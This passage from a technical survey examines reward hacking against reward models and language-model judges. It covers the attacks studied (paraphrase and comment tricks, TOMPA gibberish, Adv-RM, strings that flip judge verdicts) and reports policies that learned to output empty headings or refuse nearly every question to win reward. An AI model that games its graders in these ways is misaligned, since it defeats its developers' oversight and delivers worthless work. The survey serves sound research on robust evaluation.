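By the definition given at the start, a copied sentence is not an adversarial example, because the judge's verdict on it is right: the passages do support the sentence. The fault lies in the objective, which treats support as if it were the same as a good answer. Other outputs in these experiments did receive wrong verdicts:

| Output that earned a reward | Does the evidence support it? | Fault |
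|---|---|---|
| A sentence copied from the passages | Yes | Objective |
| "A film was made." | Yes, if the passages are about a film | Objective |
| Facts about garden design in a biography | Yes | Objective |
| A job title that the article never mentions | No | Verdict |
| "The passages do not contain the answer" when they do | No | Verdict |

The last case was common for the policy trained with the copy penalty. Gemma-4-31B classified 47.2% of its 3,821 refusals as replies to questions that the passages at least partly answered. A policy can therefore exploit either fault by refusing, depending on what the passages contain.

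Refusing to answer can also earn more reward than answering when every verdict is correct. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. Four of their training runs ended with a policy that refused about 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth, which began with supervised training and used a lower learning rate, kept refusals near 0.2%, so whether a policy learns to refuse nearly everything also depends on how it is trained.

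The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate judge corrects wrong verdicts but does little about a wrong objective. In the RAGTruth annotations, people found copied sentences supported 10.3 percentage points more often than authored ones, so a judge that agreed with them on every sentence would still give a higher reward for copying. If the "model" is defined as the whole reward, including the step that averages sentence scores, then a 14-word copied answer with a score near 1 is an input that the model scores wrongly. That is a reasonable way to describe reward hacking in general, but it doesn't separate the errors a more accurate judge would correct from those it would mostly leave in place.

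The two faults can also add to each other. If a judge wrongly rejects accurate paraphrases, s_a falls, so s_c − s_a grows and the model gains more from each copied sentence. Better training data for the judge would reduce that part of the incentive. Removing the rest requires changing what earns credit, as ASC and the relevance term do.

Changing the objective does not correct the judge either. ASC still depends on the checker's verdict, so an unsupported sentence earns credit if the checker wrongly accepts it. When human annotators checked one authored sentence for each of 250 questions, they found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training with ASC and 24.8% after.

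## Attacks on reward models that output a single number

Developers who train chatbots on general requests often have no source document or reference answer to compare a response with. Many instead use a reward model trained on human preferences, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number rating the response's quality. These models are structured much like entailment classifiers and have similar weaknesses. Simple rewording can reverse their rankings, and trained attackers can find gibberish that scores far above a good answer.

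### What reward models share with entailment classifiers

Both kinds of model usually start from a pretrained language model, which turns a text into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the network. A linear layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. An entailment classifier does this once per label, and a reward model does it only once:

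r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden state (usually at the last token), w is the list of weights and b is a constant.

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard pairwise loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

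where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between their scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. An entailment classifier makes a similar calculation, but it compares the scores of three labels for one text, while a reward model compares the scores of two texts.

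This loss leaves three things open:

- The level of the scores: adding 10 points to both responses changes nothing, so a score has meaning only next to other scores for the same prompt. This is harmless in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.
- The highest possible score: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the scores have no ceiling. With log P(entailment) as the reward, a false acceptance can at best tie with a perfect answer, because the reward cannot exceed zero. With a preference-trained model, it can score far above every good answer.
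- The scores of all other texts: the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. For anything else, the score depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Entailment classifiers also have the last of these problems, but preference datasets are often smaller than entailment datasets. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained one of their reward models on 42,537 pairs, while the entailment dataset SNLI has 570,000. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, expect reward models to pick up accidental clues in their data, as entailment classifiers do when they rely on label clues and word overlap. In preference data, for example, people choose the longer response more often, so a model can learn to reward length.

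A reward model has no premise that the response must match, and that requirement was one likely obstacle for universal triggers aimed at "entailment". A reward model does read the prompt, but many qualities that people like, such as detail and clear formatting, are much the same for every prompt. If the model overvalues one of them, a policy can add it to every response. The difference is one of degree, since phrases such as "the document discusses" also raised consistency scores whatever the document was about.

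### Rewording that should not change the ranking

Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. They changed the prompts and responses in 28 ways that should leave the better response better, then tested seven single-score reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. They also tested four language models, including GPT-4o, that choose between two responses directly.

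The table shows the accuracy of one single-score model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and of GPT-4o before and after some of these changes.

| Change | Skywork 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Put ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% → 92% | 88% → 87% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% → 75% | 85% → 79% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 85% → 76% |
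| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong mathematics solutions | 95% → 73% | 79% → 59% |
| Add "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 69% |
| Add each program to the end of the other, where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 45% |

A model that scores below 50% ranks the worse response first more often than not. GPT-4o's results show that the problem also affects models that don't output a single number. The ranking of the reward models changed too. The best of the seven single-score models on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

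Only some of these failures would help a policy. Some of the 28 changes affect only the prompt, which a policy does not control. Paraphrases and look-alike letters affect both responses, so the errors they cause may not favour any particular way of writing. Comments are easier to exploit, because a policy can write "# good" after every line of a faulty program.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the scores of correct solutions fell and those of wrong solutions rose. The box itself therefore seems to raise the score, and a policy could exploit this by boxing its answers even when they are wrong.

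To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in the training data and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is the strength of the penalty, set to 10. This version trains on ratings of single responses instead of pairs. If a human rates a response 2.0 and the model scores it 2.0 but scores its paraphrase 1.4, the rating term is zero and the penalty is 10 × (2.0 − 1.4)², or 3.6.

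The next table compares accuracy on RewardBench and on the altered versions, averaged over all the changes that apply.

| Type of prompt | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the models more robust to changes that look nothing like paraphrases, but their accuracy dropped less partly because it started lower. On difficult chat prompts, the drop from the original test to the altered one shrank by about 8 points, of which 4.2 came from doing worse on the original test and 3.6 from doing better on the altered one. On safety prompts, the model trained with the penalty did worse on both tests.

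The new model was still more useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Language-model judges preferred the new model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the rate was 57% to 58% for these choices, but only 52% for a policy trained on such choices. The 52% could easily be chance, since the sample had at most 250 pairs.

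### Training a policy to look for bad responses

Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand and applied the same ones to every model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find the mistakes of one particular reward model. By their definition, an attack succeeds if it produces two responses to a prompt such that

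r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while g(x, y₁) < g(x, y₂)

where r is the score from the model under attack and g is the true quality, as judged by people or a trusted model. The definition requires the attack to reverse a ranking. Raising the score of a response is not enough, because the response might have improved.

The attacker can't use true quality as its training signal, since that would require a human rating for every sample. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead. The attacker's reward is

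r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x), and r₁(x, y) − C otherwise

Here r₁ is the target's score and r₂ the second model's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to that prompt, and C is a constant that always makes the second case worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that both models score at 1 gets a reward of −9, but the reward rises to 31 if the second model scores it at −3. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

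Two reward models often disagree on unfamiliar text because their training data don't determine how it should be scored. In a test with simulated preferences, the two models differed only in the order of their training examples. Their disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but on the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. Bukharin and colleagues therefore used disagreement to find bad examples, and argue that penalising it throughout policy training would mostly add noise.

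The attacks targeted three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. People and two language models then compared each attack response with an ordinary one.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Flaw that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 71% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
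| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

The human figures come from about 50 pairs per model, so they could be off by several points or more. Llama 405B's low result for the second target may partly reflect its own errors as a judge, since Bukharin and colleagues suspect that some examples that fool reward models also fool language-model judges. The flaws differ from model to model, and few of the attacks worked on another reward model, as a later section describes.

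TextFooler, the synonym attack that worked well on BERT, did much worse here, succeeding in 13% to 20% of cases by the human ratings. Replacing a few words usually changes a response's quality and score only slightly, so the attack seldom reverses a ranking. An entailment classifier, by contrast, has a fixed boundary between labels that a small edit can cross.

A policy trained normally on the reward model, but for three times as long as was best for quality, also found few bad responses, with a success rate of 18% to 24% by the human ratings. In the simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a response as a success only if the target scored it above average and its true quality was among the worst. On new prompts, the overtrained policy succeeded 1.3% of the time and Adv-RM succeeded every time. The overtrained policy mostly wrote good responses with minor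 faults, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds mistakes in a reward model that an ordinary training run may not reach.

### Retraining on what the attacker finds

Adv-RM's responses can also serve as training data without human labelling. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary responses, marked the ordinary response as preferred, and added the pairs to the original dataset. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack on it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

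Retraining BERT on TextFooler's examples, by contrast, barely helped against a new attack. The difference may be because the examples Adv-RM finds share obvious flaws, such as missing punctuation, which a model can easily learn to penalise. That would also explain why adding more than about 1,000 of them made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are too similar and that the model overfits to them.

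Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Their best performance in the simulated setting was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delayed the decline in quality. Language models and another reward model, not people, judged these policies. The repair tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

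Adv-RM also misses errors that both reward models share. The attacker gets little reward for finding a bad response that both models overrate, so the error never enters the new training data. The failure of a third attack therefore shows that Adv-RM has no more mistakes it can detect, but others may remain.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a normal language model, so most of what it writes still resembles language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a method called TOMPA. The attacker writes ordinary text, and a fixed code replaces every token with another before the text reaches the reward model. If the code turns "the" into "Concat", for example, the reward model receives "Concat" wherever the attacker wrote "the". Training then makes the attacker's original tokens more likely when the scrambled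 version scores well. The attacker can therefore keep sampling familiar words while it explores strings that no language model would normally write.

Zhang and colleagues tried two codes. The first randomly reshuffles the vocabulary. The second relies on different language models numbering their tokens differently, so decoding one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary produces nonsense. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights, and it uses no second reward model.

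The targets were two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 8 billion parameters, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2. The success rate is the share of 800 responses, eight for each of 100 prompts, that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama version: average score | Success | Qwen version: average score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
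| GPT-5 answers | +17.5 | – | +8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's vocabulary | +33.6 | 97.6% | +16.9 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random reshuffling | +43.8 | 100% | +14.8 | 92.9% |

In one case, the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

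Without an upper limit, scores can grow very far apart. The reshuffled text scores about 26 points higher on average than the GPT-5 answers. Under the pairwise loss, a gap of that size implies that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer with a probability of about four in a trillion.

The reward models gave random tokens low scores. The attacker's reshuffled text also scored low before training, averaging −18.2 on the Llama version and beating GPT-5 in about 1% of cases. The high scores therefore come from particular patterns found through training, not from a general tendency to score unfamiliar text highly.

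The score also depends on where the text ends. Responses from the other-vocabulary attack scored above +30 on average at their full 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792, so the last eighth of the text accounts for most of the reward. They conclude that the effect depends on length. It may also depend on which tokens come last, since a reward model that computes its score from the last token's hidden state could be especially sensitive to them. Cutting the text changes both its length and its final tokens, so this test cannot separate the two explanations.

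### Whether a trained policy would write gibberish

A KL penalty should discourage gibberish, because the starting model almost never writes it. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and ∝ means "is proportional to". This policy prefers a gibberish response g to a good answer a only if

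r(x, g) − r(x, a) > β·[log π_ref(a | x) − log π_ref(g | x)]

As a rough example, suppose the starting model gives each of 2,048 gibberish tokens a log-probability of −10, and each of 500 tokens in a good answer −1. The difference in brackets is then about 20,000. With β = 0.04, the gibberish would need to score about 800 points higher than the good answer, but TOMPA's average advantage was 26. That would be enough only if β were below about 0.0013. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because repetition makes the later tokens easier to predict. GRPO also rescales the rewards and averages the penalty over tokens, which changes the trade-off.

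Even without a KL penalty, a policy would have to generate the gibberish once before training could reinforce it, and given the numbers above, the starting model would practically never do so. TOMPA avoids this problem because its attacker samples ordinary words, which code then scrambles. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the KL penalty. Their result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training would produce gibberish.

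Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that a reward model can tolerate milder faults, such as misspellings and odd capitalisation, without leading the policy towards them, as long as the starting model doesn't write that way. The Adv-RM experiments fit this view, since the overtrained policy mostly wrote good responses with small quirks.

The argument is weaker for errors closer to normal writing. Suppose a policy leaves out 30 punctuation marks and each omission lowers the log-probability by 5. With β = 0.04, the policy needs a gain of only 6 points to offset the total drop of 150, compared with 800 points for the gibberish. Repeating the prompt probably needs an even smaller gain, because language models copy text easily. The empty answers in the previous section, such as "A film was made.", were ordinary English, and the next section describes other ordinary-looking strings that fool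 graders.

A KL penalty also doesn't help when the text comes from a source other than the model being trained. Developers use reward models to select training data and screen responses, and websites could use them to rank content. In these cases, whoever supplies the text can submit gibberish directly. TOMPA needs only a score for each attempt, so anyone who can query the reward model many times could run a similar search.

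### Looking for mistakes in fluent text

If fluent mistakes are the ones a policy is most likely to find, a repair should concentrate on them. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, searches for them without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write responses that people would reject. At each step, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token v that maximises

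r(x, y + v) + α·log π⁻(v | x, y)

where y is the text so far, y + v is the same text with v added, π⁻ is the reversed model, and α sets how much fluency counts. A similar search with a normally trained model looks for good responses that score too low. In one example, the search turned a rejected response with a score of 2.84 into a version full of misspellings that scored 6.03, while the preferred response scored only 3.38.

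Allowing ten or more candidates per step produced more overrated responses, but the text was less readable. This suggests that the reward model's mistakes are more common in text that is less like normal writing, where a KL penalty gives more protection.

REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, adds the corrected pairs to the data and trains a new model from scratch. This added 4,253 pairs to a dataset of 42,537. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but with 512 test pairs each, both differences could be due to chance. Training from scratch was necessary because fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

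On average, the new models were less sensitive to added length, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this by altering the preferred response and checking whether its score fell below that of the rejected one. This test measures false rejections, but the errors a policy can exploit during training are false acceptances. They also trained policies on the repaired model's scores, which provides more relevant evidence. Gemini, which they used as a judge, rated these policies' responses slightly less harmful than those of policies trained on the original reward model, and the text was about as readable.

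## Language-model judges that accept empty or wrong answers

Several language-model judges approve answers that consist of a single punctuation mark, even when they can compare the output with a reference answer, which should be easier than rating quality in general. Some policies trained on such verdicts have stopped answering questions altogether.

### Grading as an entailment question

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, grade a model's answer by testing whether it entails the reference answer. The model's answer is the premise and the reference is the hypothesis, each with the question in front of it. For example, their data includes the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, with the reference answer "yes". A model replied that both were American. String matching fails because the reply doesn't contain the word "yes", but together with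 the question, the reply entails the reference. On 3,000 answers with human verdicts, an off-the-shelf NLI classifier matched the human verdict 83.6% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o.

Whether an empty answer should pass an entailment test depends on the direction of the test. A consistency checker uses the output as the hypothesis, so an output that contains almost no information can pass. In reference grading the output is the premise, and a blank answer contains no name, date or number from which the reference could follow, so approving it is an error. Mathematics complicates this because the question alone determines the answer. A judge given the question could derive the reference without the output, so it must give credit only for what the output adds.

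A test that requires two answers to entail each other can be too strict. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin." and a sentence that also gave the year he published his book. An NLI classifier gave these pairs an average score of only 0.291 over the two directions. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) uses a looser standard, under which an answer matches if it has at least as much relevant information as the reference and no more irrelevant information. One reason to use a general language model as the judge is that developers can describe a standard like this in a prompt.

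*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes training systems that call the language-model judge only after a rule-based checker has rejected an answer. This recovers correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected, but it doesn't protect against empty answers, because the checker rejects those too and they then go to the judge.

### The verdict as a gap between two scores

A typical judge prompt contains the question, the output and the reference, and asks for "yes" or "no". The model computes a raw score for every token it could write next, and the verdict depends on two of them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the difference as

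F = z_No − z_Yes = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b

Here z_No and z_Yes are the model's scores for "No" and "Yes", h is its last hidden state, w_No and w_Yes are the lists of weights that turn h into those scores, and b is a constant. The judge approves the output when F is negative. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^F), which is 12% for F = 2 and 62% for F = −0.5.

A reward model computes its score in the same way, as a weighted sum of the hidden state, but a judge's developer usually keeps only the sign of F. Moving F from 0.1 to −0.1 then gives the full reward, while moving it from 5 to 0.1 gives none. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) instead used the gap F, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so that every small shift towards "yes" raised the reward.

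The formula does not guarantee that h reflects a comparison between the output and the reference. Any feature of the text that moves h in the right direction makes approval more likely.

### A policy that wrote only the opening of a solution

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each answer with a reference. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

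After training, the policy received 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only the same two-word heading, which introduced a line of reasoning. Nearly all the other outputs introduced a step-by-step solution but didn't give one. The judge approved about 90% of these outputs.

The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, but the penalty for such a short output is small. Suppose the starting model writes only the heading in one of every 10,000 attempts. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2, from the starting model. Its penalty is therefore about 0.09, while the reward for approval is 1. The gibberish in the previous section contained thousands of unlikely tokens and would incur a much larger penalty. This calculation is rough because the training also rescaled the rewards.

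A KL penalty can still limit reward hacking against a language-model judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy trained on school arithmetic, with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the true answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy began adding brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score climbed steeply, but accuracy on the test set peaked early. Either a KL penalty or a penalty on the size of the training gradient prevented most of this.

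### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues next tested ten fixed answers on questions from five datasets. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were words or phrases that introduce a solution, three of them not in English. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, averaged over the ten. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains harder high-school problems, and AIME is a competition for strong students. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any dataset.

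| Judge | Mixed subjects | Open reasoning questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
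| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

The averages understate the risk in training, because a policy needs only one answer that the judge reliably accepts. General-Verifier, the small model that Ma and colleagues trained to compare answers, accepted the ten answers on AIME 14.7% of the time on average, but it accepted one of them 87.0% of the time. A judge's results on one dataset are also a poor guide to its results on another. Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted an empty answer to the mixed-subject questions, but it accepted a blank space for 57.7% of the MATH problems.

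These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary just as widely. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one trivial string on 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted the other answers. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same developer, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of the problems.

Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest, but its verdicts hardly agreed with human ones. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed well with humans and had fairly low false acceptance rates, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

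Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. A judge that solved the problem correctly could then accept a wrong answer from the policy. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, which makes it harder for the judge to find its own solution. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open reasoning questions, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Removing the question also makes some answers impossible to judge. For example, nobody can tell whether "both were American" matches "yes" without the question.

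Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce these errors. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate of accepting empty or wrong answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Retraining a judge on truncated answers

To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. This sentence typically restates the task, as in "we need to find the mode, median, and average of the donation amounts". They gave all 20,000 the verdict "no", checked that none matched the ten test answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data.

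| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average false acceptance | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| With 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge produced most of the improvement, and adding truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on the same data averaged 0.8%, and its highest rate was 5.4%. The extra "no" examples did not make the smaller judge noticeably too strict. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the version trained on the original data.

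The repair also worked on punctuation marks, even though the added examples were all sentences. The ten test answers were fixed in advance, however, so these results do not show whether a new search would find other answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Replacing an answer and adding to a wrong one

Li and colleagues searched for short strings that a language model might plausibly write and that turn a judge's "no" into "yes". They measured the effect with a replacement test, where the string is the whole answer, and an appending test, where the string follows a wrong answer. They made the wrong answers by putting another question's reference answer into a stock sentence.

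In the replacement test, the strings fooled six general-purpose judges on more than 90% of prompts for 22 of 24 pairs of judge and dataset. This figure counts a prompt if any string in a large pool works. The median string, used alone, worked on 30.3% of prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the rate grew with the number of strings as follows:

| Strings tried | Prompts fooled by at least one |
|---|---|
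| 1 | 32.7% |
| 10 | 61.5% |
| 70 | 71.0% |
| 936 | 99.85% |

If the strings worked independently, ten that each fooled the judge on 32.7% of prompts would together fool it on 98%. The actual figure is much lower because the best strings mostly work on the same prompts. The ten answers that Zhao and colleagues chose by hand fooled this judge on 68.0% of prompts in this dataset, slightly more than the ten highest-ranked strings from the search. At least in this case, the search had an advantage because it found more strings, not because its best ones were stronger.

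The next table compares results from the two tests, averaged over four datasets. The "repaired 7B judge" comes from Zhao and colleagues. The two tests used somewhat different pools of strings, so the comparison is approximate.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
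| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 5.8% | 0% |

The replacement test measures whether a judge requires an answer at all, while the appending test measures whether a string can make it accept an answer that visibly conflicts with the reference. In entailment terms, an empty answer is neutral towards the reference and a wrong one contradicts it. Universal triggers for NLI classifiers were likewise less effective on contradictions than on other pairs. If large judges do fill in missing answers with their own solutions, that would also explain part of the gap between the two tests, because a wrong answer is not missing.

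Both tests matter because a policy can leave out the answer or add text to a wrong one. Neither test measures how often a policy would do so, because Li and colleagues supplied the strings.

The strings also work for different reasons on different judges. When Li and colleagues discarded every string with formatting markers or words such as "answer" and "yes", the replacement rate on a separate pool fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B. A single everyday word won Qwen3-30B's approval on 50% to 87% of prompts, depending on the dataset. A developer could therefore protect Omni-Judge largely by cleaning its input, but Qwen3-30B needs retraining. The strings also raised scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model (see the next section).

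### Training against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. On strings from other model families, which were not in the training data, the judge's false acceptance rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. A later search with a different random seed found new strings that raised the rate to about 10%.

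They then used the original and hardened judges to train a policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, without showing it any of the strings. Each run used 500 problems and produced 8,000 outputs. A run counted as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of those outputs.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
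| Median wrong approvals per run, MATH | 168 | 40 |
| Median wrong approvals per run, GSM8K | 86 | 17 |
| Correct outputs, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Correct outputs, GSM8K | 6.2% | 12.8% |

With only ten runs per condition, the difference between three collapses and none could easily be chance. The number of wrong approvals per run is better evidence, and it fell clearly on both datasets. The worst GSM8K run with the original judge had 5,629 wrong approvals.

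Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrongly approved outputs were empty. The policies had mostly found this simplest exploit rather than the more elaborate strings from the search. The hardened judge almost eliminated the exploit, with 74 such approvals instead of 11,594. Even so, the policy's answers averaged fewer than 30 words over the last 30 steps in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, compared with five of ten with the original judge.

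A stronger policy relied less on the judge's mistakes. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and the original judge, three runs had between 96 and 191 wrong approvals. Replacing the judge with General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning, made things worse, and all five runs collapsed. When a solution broke off before the answer, the verifier often supplied the missing answer in its own reasoning and then approved the solution.

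### Which weakness a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Their prediction, called exposure, is therefore the expected number of rewarded samples per training step:

exposure = N · p · a

where N is the number of outputs per step, p is the share of outputs in which the starting policy writes the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern with a 90% acceptance rate that appears 1% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner.

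The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepts them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the policy to write them at controlled rates before reward training. In all 12 main runs where the policy then exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in only 6 of them. The policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs, and three control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

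The result agrees with the planted-trigger experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. It also shows why a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the patterns the policy was writing.

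Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where most outputs fail, so GRPO gives a large advantage to any output that is rewarded. A falsely accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

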